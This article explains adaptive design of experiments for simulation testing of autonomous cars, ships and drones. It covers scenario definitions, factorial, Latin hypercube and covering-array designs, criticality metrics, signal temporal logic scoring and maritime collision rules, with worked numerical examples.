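# Adaptive design of experiments for testing autonomous systems in simulation

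## What is being tested, and why tests must be chosen

Adaptive design of experiments is a way of choosing tests one at a time or in small batches, using the results so far to decide what to run next. Engineers use it to test autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, ships and drones. They work mostly in simulation, because these systems can meet far more situations than anyone could stage on a test track. Simulation costs less than track testing, but each run still takes computing time, and no computing budget is large enough to cover every possible situation. Engineers therefore try to use their limited runs on the tests that reveal most about when the system is unsafe.

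### The system and its operating conditions

The system under test is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose behaviour the simulation examines. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical automated driving system into four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser), perception identifies lanes, obstacles and traffic lights in the data, planning picks a path, and control sends the steering and braking commands. A tester may examine the whole system or a single module. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a single component from aviation, a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image (*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, 2023). They varied the aircraft's glide angle and its distance from the runway, used a flight simulator to render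 the view, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway.

Whether an error counts as a failure depends on how much of the system is being tested. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2021) describes a camera-based detector that loses the car in front for one frame because of sudden glare. This is a failure in a test of the detector alone, but probably not in a test of the whole vehicle, because the software that tracks objects from frame to frame makes up for the missed detection. Errors can also arise from interactions between modules that each work well alone. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang et al., 2021) notes that testing one module at a time scales better but misses these interactions.

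Most adaptive methods treat the system as a black box, meaning that the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without using any knowledge of the system's internals. Formal verification instead proves safety from a mathematical model of those internals. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) judged neural networks with millions of parameters generally too large for such proofs. Black-box testing can handle these networks and find failures, but a finite number of runs over a continuous range of conditions cannot prove that no failure remains.

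A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes in these conditions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A shuttle's domain might be one campus, in daylight, at speeds below 40 km/h. Narrowing the domain is the usual way to limit what testers must examine, but even a narrow domain contains quantities that vary continuously, such as sun angle and road friction. A domain's boundaries can also be vague, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no method that defines a domain completely.

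### From a described scenario to one test case

Engineers use scenarios to turn an operational design domain into something a simulator can run. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) sets out three levels of detail that became standard in the field. A functional scenario is a description in words; the paper's example is a car following a truck round a curve on a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and ranges, here for lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, plus conditions such as the truck being ahead of the car. The ranges may have probability distributions. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, and a simulator can run only concrete scenarios. The tester must still decide what counts as success, so *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing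 for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria.

A small example shows all three levels and can be solved by hand. In the functional scenario, a car drives towards a stopped obstacle and brakes. The logical scenario gives the car a speed v between 10 and 30 m/s (36 to 108 km/h) and puts the obstacle at a distance d between 20 and 100 m when the car detects it. The parameter space here is the rectangle of all combinations of v and d, and each point in it is a possible test case.

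The car reacts after 0.5 s, during which it covers 0.5v metres. It then brakes at 8 m/s², which takes a further v²/(2 × 8) = v²/16 metres. The test score is the gap that remains when the car has stopped:

score = d − 0.5v − v²/16

A test passes if its score is positive and fails if it is negative, and lower scores are worse. Suppose the obstacle is 50 m ahead. At 20 m/s, the car uses 10 m to react and 25 m to brake, so it stops 15 m short and scores +15. At 28 m/s, it needs 14 m to react and 49 m to brake. That is 13 m more than it has, so it scores −13 and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

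The failure region is the part of the rectangle where d is less than 0.5v + v²/16. Its edge, the failure boundary, rises from about 14.3 m/s at 20 m to 30 m/s at 71.25 m. Integrating 0.5v + v²/16 − 20 between those two speeds gives an area of about 361, out of 1,600 for the whole rectangle, so about 23% of the parameter space fails. A real system has no formula to integrate, so the tester must use the scores at the points the simulator has run to infer the rest.

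One ambiguity in the three levels matters for simulation. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original definition left open whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the entire course of events. The paper calls the first kind attribute-level and the second, which is a full record of what happened, trajectory-level. Testers specify the attribute level because they want to find out what the system does next. In this formalism, a logical scenario maps points of the parameter space to concrete scenarios and assumes deterministic models, so the same point always produces the same run. This assumption holds for the braking car but not for a simulator with random sensor noise, where a single run is not enough to judge a point because the system may pass one run and fail the next.

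### Why nobody can run everything

The obvious plan is to pick evenly spaced values of each parameter and run every combination. The number of runs is then the number of values per parameter raised to the power of the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Runs with 11 values each | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 1,331 | 22 hours |
| 6 | 1,771,561 | 3.4 years |
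| 10 | about 26 billion | about 49,000 years |

Running a thousand machines in parallel cuts the times by a factor of 1,000, but each added parameter multiplies them by 11. A grid with 11 values per parameter is also coarse. In the braking example, the grid points are 2 m/s and 8 m apart, so a small failure region could lie between them.

These figures also assume that each parameter keeps one value throughout a run. Corso and colleagues consider disturbances that change from moment to moment, so the tester chooses a whole sequence of values. If a simulated pedestrian can take any of 11 accelerations at each of 20 time steps, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

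Testing on real roads instead would take too long. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to establish, with 95% confidence, that a system is 20% safer than an average human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover that distance.

The law nevertheless covers cases that nobody has tested. The European Commission's regulation, in its original 2022 text, sets requirements from which pass/fail criteria can be derived for all safety-relevant combinations of parameters in the approved operating conditions. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle safely handles even the untested situations within those operating conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in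 June 2026, including a shared validation method. Someone therefore has to choose a small set of runs and infer from them how the vehicle would handle the rest.

### The test loop

Adaptive testing makes that choice in a loop:

1. Choose a test case.
2. Simulate it.
3. Score the run.
4. Update what the results so far imply about cases not yet run.
5. Choose again, and carry on until the budget is gone or some other stopping rule applies.

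The update often uses a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the score of each untried case, along with the prediction's uncertainty. Moss and colleagues refit such a model in every round. *SimFusion* (2026), a method for automated driving, instead keeps a population of scenarios. It runs and scores them, favours those closest to failure as parents, and creates new ones by combining parameters from two parents, such as the car's speed and a pedestrian's distance, and then adding small random changes. When the budget runs out, it returns every scenario that broke the pass/fail rule.

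On each pass through the loop, the tester must choose between exploitation, which means testing where the results so far predict bad scores, and exploration, which means testing where the prediction is most uncertain, usually because no earlier run was nearby. Suppose the tester of the braking car has run the two cases above, which scored +15 at 20 m/s and −13 at 28 m/s, both with the obstacle at 50 m. To exploit these results, the tester might try something like 29 m/s and 45 m, which does score worse, at −22. To explore, the tester might try an untested corner, say 11 m/s and 22 m, which passes with a score of about +9.

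The exploratory run seems wasted on this car, but it could have revealed a second failure region if the camera lost sight of low obstacles at close range. That region would be in the slow, near corner, and a tester who kept testing around the first failure would never find it. A tester who only explores, however, spends most runs confirming that safe regions are safe. How to divide the runs between exploring and testing near known failures depends on what the tester wants to know.

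### Three goals that call for different tests

Some testers want to find any failure, so that the developers can fix its cause. Corso and colleagues call this falsification. Random sampling is enough when failures are common. On the braking car, it finds one after four or five tries on average. In a mature system, where perhaps one point in 100,000 fails, it would take 100,000 tries on average, so the search has to move toward lower scores. On the braking car, such a search would end at the worst corner, 30 m/s and 20 m, where the score is −51.25.

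That corner is nearly useless for mapping where the failures lie. A crash at top speed with the obstacle 20 m away does not help predict the outcome at 20 m/s and 40 m, where the car stops with 5 m to spare. The most informative runs for a map are near the failure boundary, where the outcome is uncertain. They must cover the whole boundary and also search for other failure regions. Falsification methods are poorly suited to this. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that these methods often settle on one failure, for example the likeliest or the worst, without exploring where else the system fails.

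Estimating how often the system would fail in use requires the exposure distribution, which describes how often each combination of parameters occurs in real operation. Neither a failure nor a map contains this information. The 23% computed above is a share of the rectangle, not a failure rate. No speed in the range causes a crash when the obstacle is more than 71.25 m away. If 95% of real encounters begin beyond that distance, the car fails in at most 5% of encounters, however the speeds are distributed. For this estimate, the most valuable runs are in conditions that are both common and likely to produce a failure. Corso and colleagues also list an intermediate task, finding the single most likely failure, which requires the exposure distribution but no estimate of a rate.

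Moss and colleagues reasonably argue that a tester who estimates the failure probability also gets the other results, since the estimate requires a picture of the whole set of failures. But their own method shows how much the goals differ in the runs they require. Each round makes three runs, each chosen by a different rule. One is placed where the model is most uncertain, another at the predicted failure boundary, and the last is drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to how often those conditions occur. A tester looking for a single counterexample would not need all three.

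### Where the approach came from

The oldest source of adaptive test design is the statistical design of experiments, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and 1930s for agricultural trials. A field trial takes a season, so the experimenter plans all the plots beforehand, and repeats treatments because soil and weather vary. In the 1980s statisticians adapted these ideas to computer models. A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input, so there is no reason to repeat a run, and runs are fast enough that one result can guide the next. To predict the results of runs they had not made, the statisticians adopted kriging, a method that mining engineers had devised to estimate ore grades between boreholes.

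Software engineers developed a different approach, search-based software testing, which goes back to the 1970s and treats the choice of program inputs as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a number that falls as the program nears a fault, then searches for inputs that lower it. SimFusion's breeding of scenarios is an example of this approach. The statistical approach had been applied to self-driving cars by 2017, when Huang, Lam and Zhao, in *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles*, used kriging to pick each test from the results of earlier ones. They wanted to reduce the cost of physical runs on a test track.

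## Designs fixed before the first run

The simplest way to pick a small set of runs is to list them all before starting. Statisticians call such a list a design and have many methods for making one. They call each adjustable quantity a factor, and the values it takes in the tests are its levels. Every design depends on an earlier decision about which factors to vary and over what ranges, and a mistake in that decision does not show up in the test results.

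### Choosing the factors

Experts usually choose which factors to vary and over what ranges. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025) tested whether an autonomous search-and-rescue vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg would spot a vessel in distress. They limited the study to twelve factors that the company's specialists thought relevant, including wind speed (0 to 20 m/s), wave height (0 to 10 m), visibility and camera resolution. For cars, many factors and ranges come from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, a European body that rates the safety of new models.

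Such lists can leave out conditions that matter. For example, Parashar and Fan (2026) point out in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* that Euro NCAP's template for a car braking ahead varies only the speeds of the two cars and omits roadworks. They drew their own templates from the US road safety regulator's records of 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles. Each template combines a type of road, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there are roadworks. Of 25 possible templates, 14 occurred in the usable records. They sorted these records into 20 clusters and had a language model write one scenario for each cluster.

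The system under test was a simple driving policy that adjusts its speed to keep a safe gap. It crashed in four of the 20 scenarios as first written. Three of those four came from records that mentioned roadworks, and in the fourth the language model had added roadworks by mistake. The policy reacted well to vehicles but often hit traffic cones. A test that varied only two speeds could not have revealed this problem.

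Crash records have gaps too. Only 235 of the 2,295 crashes were usable, partly because many reports had redacted descriptions, but mostly because Parashar and Fan kept only vehicles that were going straight or turning, movements their simulator could easily reproduce. This excluded crashes while reversing. The records also don't cover conditions in which automated vehicles have not yet driven.

Leaving out a factor amounts to fixing it at one value. Suppose the road in the braking example can be wet, which halves the car's deceleration to 4 m/s². The car that scored +15 at 20 m/s with the obstacle at 50 m now needs 10 m to react and 50 m to brake, so it scores −10. The failure region grows from 23% of the rectangle to 52%. Simulating more speeds and distances on dry roads would not reveal these additional failures.

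Including every factor also causes problems, because the same number of runs must then cover more factors. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) used sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each factor affects the outcome, to help testers decide which factors to keep. Its results from a highway case study with three search methods suggest that reducing the uncertainty the parameters introduce can help some methods find critical scenarios.

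Screening uses few runs to decide which factors to drop. Haugen and colleagues set each of twelve factors to a low or high level and ran 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations. Six of the factors had a visible effect. A regression on all twelve explained 93% of the variation in the results, which the team took as a sign that the estimates were trustworthy. This is weak evidence, because a regression with twelve factors and 16 runs would explain 80% on average even if the results were shuffled at random. Two-level screening can also lead testers to drop a factor that matters only in the middle of its range or only in combination with another.

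### Factorial designs and orthogonal arrays

A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen levels. With two speeds, two distances and two road surfaces, the braking car needs eight runs:

| Run | Speed | Obstacle at | Road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m/s | 80 m | dry | +68.75 |
| 2 | 20 m/s | 40 m | dry | +5 |
| 3 | 20 m/s | 80 m | wet | +20 |
| 4 | 10 m/s | 40 m | wet | +22.5 |
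| 5 | 20 m/s | 40 m | wet | −20 |
| 6 | 20 m/s | 80 m | dry | +45 |
| 7 | 10 m/s | 40 m | dry | +28.75 |
| 8 | 10 m/s | 80 m | wet | +62.5 |

The design finds every failure that occurs at these levels, in this case only one, and shows how each factor changes the effect of the others. It cannot show what happens between or beyond the levels, such as the crash on a dry road at 28 m/s. Like the grids described earlier, it soon needs too many runs. Zhang and colleagues note that exhaustive search can guarantee full coverage of a scenario space that is fully discrete and reasonably small. With continuous parameters, the tester must first divide each range into levels, and the search covers only those levels.

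A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the full table. Runs 1 to 4 are one half and runs 5 to 8 are the other. Each half contains every pair of levels, such as high speed with a wet road, exactly once. But the car fails only when it is fast, the obstacle is near and the road is wet. That combination is in runs 5 to 8, so a tester who chose runs 1 to 4 would see four passes.

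The estimated effects are also inaccurate. Moving the obstacle from 40 m to 80 m adds exactly 40 m to every score, yet runs 1 to 4 put the effect at 30.6 m and runs 5 to 8 put it at 49.4 m. In runs 1 to 4, the only fast car on a wet road has a distant obstacle. Wet roads lower the score more at high speed, and the analysis wrongly attributes this extra reduction to the distance. Statisticians say that the effect of distance is aliased with the interaction between speed and road wetness. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, note that a good choice of fraction can alias the effects of single factors only with complicated interactions, which testers expect to be negligible.

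Each half of the table is also a small orthogonal array, a design in which any two factors take every pair of levels equally often. Larger arrays save many more runs. An array of eight runs can test up to seven factors at two levels, and one of 25 runs can test six factors at five levels, where a full factorial would need 15,625 runs.

### The search-and-rescue vessel

Haugen and colleagues used both of these arrays. After screening, they kept six factors that describe the weather and the vessel in distress, and made 25 runs with each of two camera settings. The low-resolution camera missed the vessel in distress once and the high-resolution camera missed it seven times. The team then chose a point where the specialists were unsure what the high-resolution camera would do, and made eight runs close around it, six of which failed.

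Those eight runs contain only four of the eight combinations of wind, waves and distance from the reported position, exactly like half of the braking table. The camera found the vessel only in the two runs with lighter wind, a calm sea and the shorter distance. This result fits three explanations equally well: the system fails in stronger wind or higher waves, it fails in stronger wind or at longer distance, or it fails in higher waves or at longer distance. The team also ran all 64 combinations of the six factors, and 40 failed. Each explanation predicts 48 failures, so none is quite right. When it chose the small arrays, the team had assumed that interactions between factors were insignificant, but the full set revealed interactions among several of them.

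In another eight-run array, this time with the low-resolution camera, one run failed. The team then tested points closer and closer to that failure. Every run passed when they shifted the factors up or down by 0.16% of their ranges, and every run failed when they shifted them by 0.08%. If the failure region were a six-dimensional cube of that size, it would fill at most about one part in 10¹⁵ of the parameter space, and eight runs would have had practically no chance of hitting it. It seems more likely that the region is long and thin, or that the simulator behaves oddly at those exact values.

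The whole study took 259 runs; using full factorials instead of arrays would have required 52,315. Haugen and colleagues also report that the usual approach, starting from good conditions and changing one factor at a time, would have found none of these failures. The arrays therefore quickly gave a first picture of where the vessel performs poorly, but could not establish why. The team recommends the method for systems that are not safety-critical, when resources are limited.

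### Spreading runs through continuous ranges

Speeds and distances have no natural levels, so many testers sample them from their ranges instead. With plain random sampling, 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing a failure region that fills 1% of the parameter space, and 300 runs have a 5% chance, regardless of the number of factors. However, random points leave gaps in some places and bunch together in others.

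Latin hypercube sampling, which Michael McKay and colleagues introduced in 1979, spreads the values of each factor evenly. To plan four runs of the dry braking car, the tester divides the speed and distance ranges into four equal slices each and uses every slice once. One such sample is 12.5 m/s with 70 m, 17.5 m/s with 30 m, 22.5 m/s with 90 m, and 27.5 m/s with 50 m. The last run fails. If one factor doesn't matter, the four runs still use four values of the other, whereas a two-by-two grid would use only two. Zhang and colleagues list better coverage at small sample sizes as the method's advantage.

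But the points are evenly spread only over each factor separately. Another valid Latin hypercube pairs the lowest speed with the shortest distance, and so on up to the highest speed with the longest distance. All four runs pass, because no fast car meets a near obstacle. Software can avoid this extreme case by generating many Latin hypercubes and keeping the one whose points lie farthest apart.

Sobol sequences, which Ilya Sobol published in 1967, follow a fixed rule that places new points in the largest gaps. On the braking car, the sequence begins in the middle at 20 m/s and 60 m, then moves to 25 m/s and 40 m, which fails, and 15 m/s and 80 m. The tester can stop or continue at any time and the points will still be evenly spread, whereas with a Latin hypercube the tester must choose the number of runs in advance. The standard sequence is also the same every time. *Automatic traffic scenarios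 generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues, 2022) uses it for its even coverage and repeatability to sample encounters between a cargo ship, a fast craft and a sailing boat.

Bolbot and colleagues described ship encounters using 18 parameters, too many for any sampling method to cover well. Going from 100 points to 10 million only halved the average spacing between neighbouring points, from about 25% to 12% of each parameter's range. They therefore sampled up to 10,000 encounters without running the ship's collision-avoidance system, discarded the harmless ones, grouped the rest by type of risk and proposed testing only the riskiest encounter in each group. This saves many runs, but it assumes that a system that handles the riskiest encounter also handles the milder ones. A software fault may cause a failure in a milder encounter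 but not in the riskiest one.

### Covering arrays

Some factors have discrete levels, such as rain or no rain, and software faults often appear only under a particular combination of levels. For any t factors, a covering array of strength t includes every combination of their levels in at least one run. Unlike an orthogonal array, it need not include each combination equally often, so it can be smaller.

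Ten on/off factors have 1,024 combinations, but six runs are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two factors. All ten factors are off in the first run. Each factor is then on in three of the other five runs. There are exactly ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so each factor gets a different set. Any two of these sets overlap, so any two factors are both on in at least one run. The sets differ, so each factor is also on at least once while the other is off. Lanus and colleagues note that the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, and 35 on/off factors need only eight runs.

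Any three on/off factors have eight combinations, so a covering array with six runs misses at least two of them. It can therefore miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a fast car, a wet road and a near obstacle. When a run does fail, the tester may not be able to tell which combination caused the failure.

The right strength is debated. *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from NIST, the US national measurement laboratory, cites research showing that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, and concludes that covering all combinations of five to seven would give high assurance. Its example is a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle to the car. But *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that this evidence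 comes from ordinary software such as servers and databases, and that nobody has established the limit for automated driving. Higher strengths also require many more runs. In the 2023 study, going from pairs to triples raised the number from 978 to 21,418.

### How the methods compare

Klück and colleagues compared covering arrays with random testing and with a genetic algorithm, which breeds scenarios much as SimFusion does. They tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system in a simulator. All methods used the same list of factors, which was based on Euro NCAP's protocols and included up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. The team distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and hitting either pedestrian with the front or the side of the car.

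| Method | Test suites per system | Runs per suite | Failed runs per suite, system 1 | Failed runs per suite, system 2 | Suites with all five crash types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 978 | 39 | 34 | none |
| Genetic algorithm | 10 | 837 to 1,024 | 198 | 397 | one, on system 1 |
| Covering array, pairs | 1 | 978 | 36 | 77 | on system 2 only |
| Covering array, triples | 1 | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 | on both systems |

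The genetic algorithm produced by far the most failures for its budget, but many were of the same kind. On the first system, it concentrated on scenarios where a pedestrian crossed from the right, sometimes hidden by parked cars, because those crashes were easy to find. Its results also varied widely by chance, from 109 to 661 failures per suite on the second system.

The array of triples was the only design that found every crash type on both systems, but it used more runs than the ten random and ten genetic suites for a system combined. On the first system, the ten random suites also found all five types between them. On the second, none of the roughly 19,000 random and genetic runs produced a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, while the array of triples produced 286 and the much smaller array of pairs produced one. If the random suites had contained the same mix of scenarios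 as the array of triples, they should have produced about 130. Random sampling and the array of triples must therefore have generated quite different scenarios from the same list of factors, and another way of drawing random scenarios might have done better.

Klück and colleagues conclude that the approaches complement each other, with covering arrays better at finding different crash types and genetic search better at finding many crashes quickly. The comparison covers only two related systems, and road layout was not among the factors.

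In the later study *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues improved on covering arrays by dropping their fixed levels. They argue that one value cannot represent a whole range in every setting, since a normal speed on a straight road may be extreme in a sharp bend. They made 50 faulty versions of an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and counted how many each test suite exposed. A suite of 30 scenarios with randomly drawn speeds and other continuous values exposed about as many as 80 scenarios with values fixed by experts. When they kept all 80 scenarios and drew the values at random from narrower ranges, the suite exposed significantly more.

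*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) had already combined the two ideas. The tool covers combinations of discrete conditions, then picks a map and exact values at random. In tests of Apollo 6, an open-source driving system, it found dangerous driving patterns and an inability to make simple right turns.

*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* (2025) compared testing methods by their coverage of the parameter space and their error in estimating the failure boundary. Random sampling covered 84.3% of the space with an error of 19%, and combinatorial testing covered 86.5% with an error of 14%. Importance sampling, which concentrates runs in regions that seem to matter most, covered 72.0% but had an error of only 7%. The paper's own method reached 100% coverage by its own measure, with an error of 8%.

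### What adaptive testing keeps

Adaptive methods need a fixed initial design because they have no results to learn from before the first run. The genetic algorithm of Klück and colleagues began with 40 random scenarios that together used every level of every factor at least once. Lanus and colleagues suggest beginning with a covering array when simulations take little compute, then adding runs one by one where the results are uncertain or performance changes sharply. A surrogate model also needs some scattered points before it can make predictions, and these are often chosen with a Latin hypercube or Sobol sequence.

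Fixed designs also serve as the baseline that an adaptive method should outperform with the same number of runs. A fair comparison repeats the random baseline several times, since the random suites of Klück and colleagues found between 29 and 52 failures on the first system. Adaptive methods do not always outperform this baseline. Sorokin (2024) tested an automated valet parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits with two widely used search algorithms that optimise several criteria at once. Neither algorithm was more effective than simple random search at covering the different regions where the systems failed.

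## Turning a simulation run into a score

A simulation run produces a long record of positions, speeds and sensor readings, which testers must reduce to a test score before they can compare runs. The crudest score is pass or fail. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is 50 m ahead and the tester tries 10, 15 and 20 m/s. The car passes each time, but these results don't show which speed to try next. The car stops 38.75, 28.4 and 15 m short of the obstacle. These gaps shrink by more at each step, so the tester can expect a crash not far above 20 m/s, and crashes in fact begin at about 24.6 m/s. Adaptive methods can work with pass/fail results, as Moss and colleagues did with the runway detector, but each run then provides less information.

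The braking formula also gives negative gaps, which show how much more road the car needed to stop. A simulator usually doesn't measure this, because the car stops at the obstacle and every crash leaves a gap of zero. The crash from 28 m/s with the obstacle 50 m away would score the same as the one from 30 m/s with the obstacle 20 m away, although the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s in the first and 29 m/s in the second. A tester can distinguish such crashes by scoring each one as the negative of its impact speed.

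### Distance and time

Engineers call measures of how dangerous a traffic situation is criticality metrics. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, reviewed a large set of them, many of which came from research on human drivers in the 1970s. Three of the most common are:

- **Minimum distance**: the smallest value of d(t), the distance between two road users at time t, over the whole run.
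- **Time to collision**: the time until two road users would collide if both kept moving as predicted. For a car following another at constant speed, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed.
- **Post-encroachment time**: the time between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other entering it.

Suppose car A is 30 m from the centre of a crossroads and car B, on the other road, is 45 m from it. Both drive towards the centre at 10 m/s. If the cars are treated as points, they are closest after 3.75 s, when they are 10.6 m apart. If the area where their paths cross is a square with 4 m sides, A leaves it after 3.2 s and B enters it after 4.3 s, so the post-encroachment time is 1.1 s.

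The time to collision in this example is infinite because the cars are never in the same place at the same time. Westhofen and colleagues warn that this happens at many intersections and that the measure works best when one car follows another. For example, a car at 25 m/s that is 30 m behind one at 15 m/s has a time to collision of 30/10 = 3 s. Representing the cars by their full outlines, or predicting several possible paths for each, makes the measure more useful at intersections.

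Each of these numbers becomes a test score only once the tester sets a threshold. If the minimum post-encroachment time is 1 s, the cars at the crossroads score +0.1 and pass, but if it is 2 s, they score −0.9 and fail.

Time to collision also changes from moment to moment, so the tester must decide how to summarise it. Suppose the threshold is 2 s. In one run the value drops to 1 s for half a second, and in another it stays at 1.5 s for four seconds. The first run has the worse minimum, but the second is worse if the tester multiplies each shortfall by its duration, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the first run and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the second. Westhofen and colleagues list both kinds of summary.

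### Requirements over time

Many requirements involve more than a single minimum value. For example, a ship might have to slow to 5 m/s within ten seconds whenever another vessel comes within 200 m. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for such requirements. It combines conditions on measured quantities using "and", "or", "not", and words about time such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

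A statement in this language is either true or false of a given run. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas added a number called robustness, which measures how far the run is from the point where the answer would change. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the rules for calculating it. Each basic condition has a margin, such as the distance minus 50 m. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. The run meets the requirement if the result is positive and fails it if the result is negative, which matches the convention for test scores.

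Suppose an autonomous boat must always keep at least 50 m from a moored ship and always stay below 8 m/s. The simulator records these values:

| Time | Distance | Distance margin | Speed | Speed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 m | +70 | 6.0 m/s | +2.0 |
| 10 s | 85 m | +35 | 6.5 m/s | +1.5 |
| 20 s | 62 m | +12 | 7.0 m/s | +1.0 |
| 30 s | 54 m | +4 | 7.5 m/s | +0.5 |
| 40 s | 71 m | +21 | 7.0 m/s | +1.0 |

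The distance requirement has a robustness of +4, the lowest value in its column. The boat may have come closer between two recordings, so the time step matters too. The speed requirement has a robustness of +0.5, and the combined requirement takes the lower of the two, +0.5. If the boat had passed at 51 m, the distance robustness would have dropped to +1, but the combined score would still be +0.5. A search that uses only the combined score would therefore rank the two runs equally, even though the boat came within a metre of breaking the distance requirement in the second.

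### The collision regulations at sea

Ships must follow the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREG), which were written for human navigators. The U.S. Coast Guard's edition requires ships to avoid collisions "in ample time", with changes of course that are "readily apparent" to the other vessel, and to pass at a "safe distance", but it gives no numbers for any of these. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) note in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that this flexibility was intentional, so that the rules would fit many situations.

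In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, turned eight of the rules into formulas. They concentrated on rule 17, which covers the stand-on vessel, the ship that has the right of way. The US version of the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, has three stages. The ship must first keep its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action. It must act when the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

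Pedersen and colleagues replaced these judgements with times. They drew regions around the ship to show where another ship on a collision course would be seven, five and two minutes before the closest approach. The ship must hold its course while the other is outside the seven-minute region, may turn once the other enters it, and must turn once the other enters the five-minute region. The other ship should never enter the two-minute region. The formula uses only the seven-minute and two-minute regions, so it doesn't directly check the duty to turn at five minutes. A ship that turns too late still passes if the other stays out of the two-minute region.

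The team tried the formulas on a ship that meets two others at once. One approaches head-on, so the ship should turn to starboard (right). The other crosses from the port (left) side, so the ship should hold its course. Neither of the other ships gives way. The team compared two manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Head-on ship: rule 8 (avoiding action) | Crossing ship: rule 2 (general responsibility) | Crossing ship: rule 8 | Crossing ship: rule 17 |
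|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −1.00 |
| Full circle, then turn to starboard | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

These scores run from −1 to 1. The simple turn brings the ship too close to the crossing vessel. The circle avoids this, but it is odd that a ship turning through 360 degrees gets a perfect score on a rule about keeping its course. The formula allows turns once the other ship is inside the seven-minute region, which may explain the score. A navigator on the crossing vessel might still find the circle confusing.

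The formula also leaves out the reason for acting. Under the law, the stand-on vessel may act when the other ship's inaction becomes apparent, which depends on what the stand-on vessel's crew can see and how the other ship behaves, but a fixed time of seven minutes doesn't account for either. Pedersen and colleagues describe their limits as examples that vary with ship type and location, and plan to adjust them using recorded ship tracks, accident reports and interviews with navigators.

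Experts can also disagree about what a rule means before they choose any numbers. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, gave the stand-on rule the lowest priority, because a ship that stands on may have to give way after the other ship changes course. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach rule 13, which requires an overtaking ship to keep clear until it has passed, even if the angle between the ships changes. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want human testers to spot-check the automatic scores and examine individual runs.

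### Crashes that no system could avoid

A low score may mean that the crash was unavoidable rather than that the system was at fault. To stop within a distance d from speed v, a car needs a deceleration of at least v²/(2d). Dividing this by the strongest braking available gives the brake threat number. At 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. In the braking example, the crash at 28 m/s with the obstacle at 50 m has a brake threat number of 7.84/8 = 0.98, so a car that reacted instantly would have stopped just in time. At 30 m/s and 20 m, the number is 22.5/8 = 2.8.

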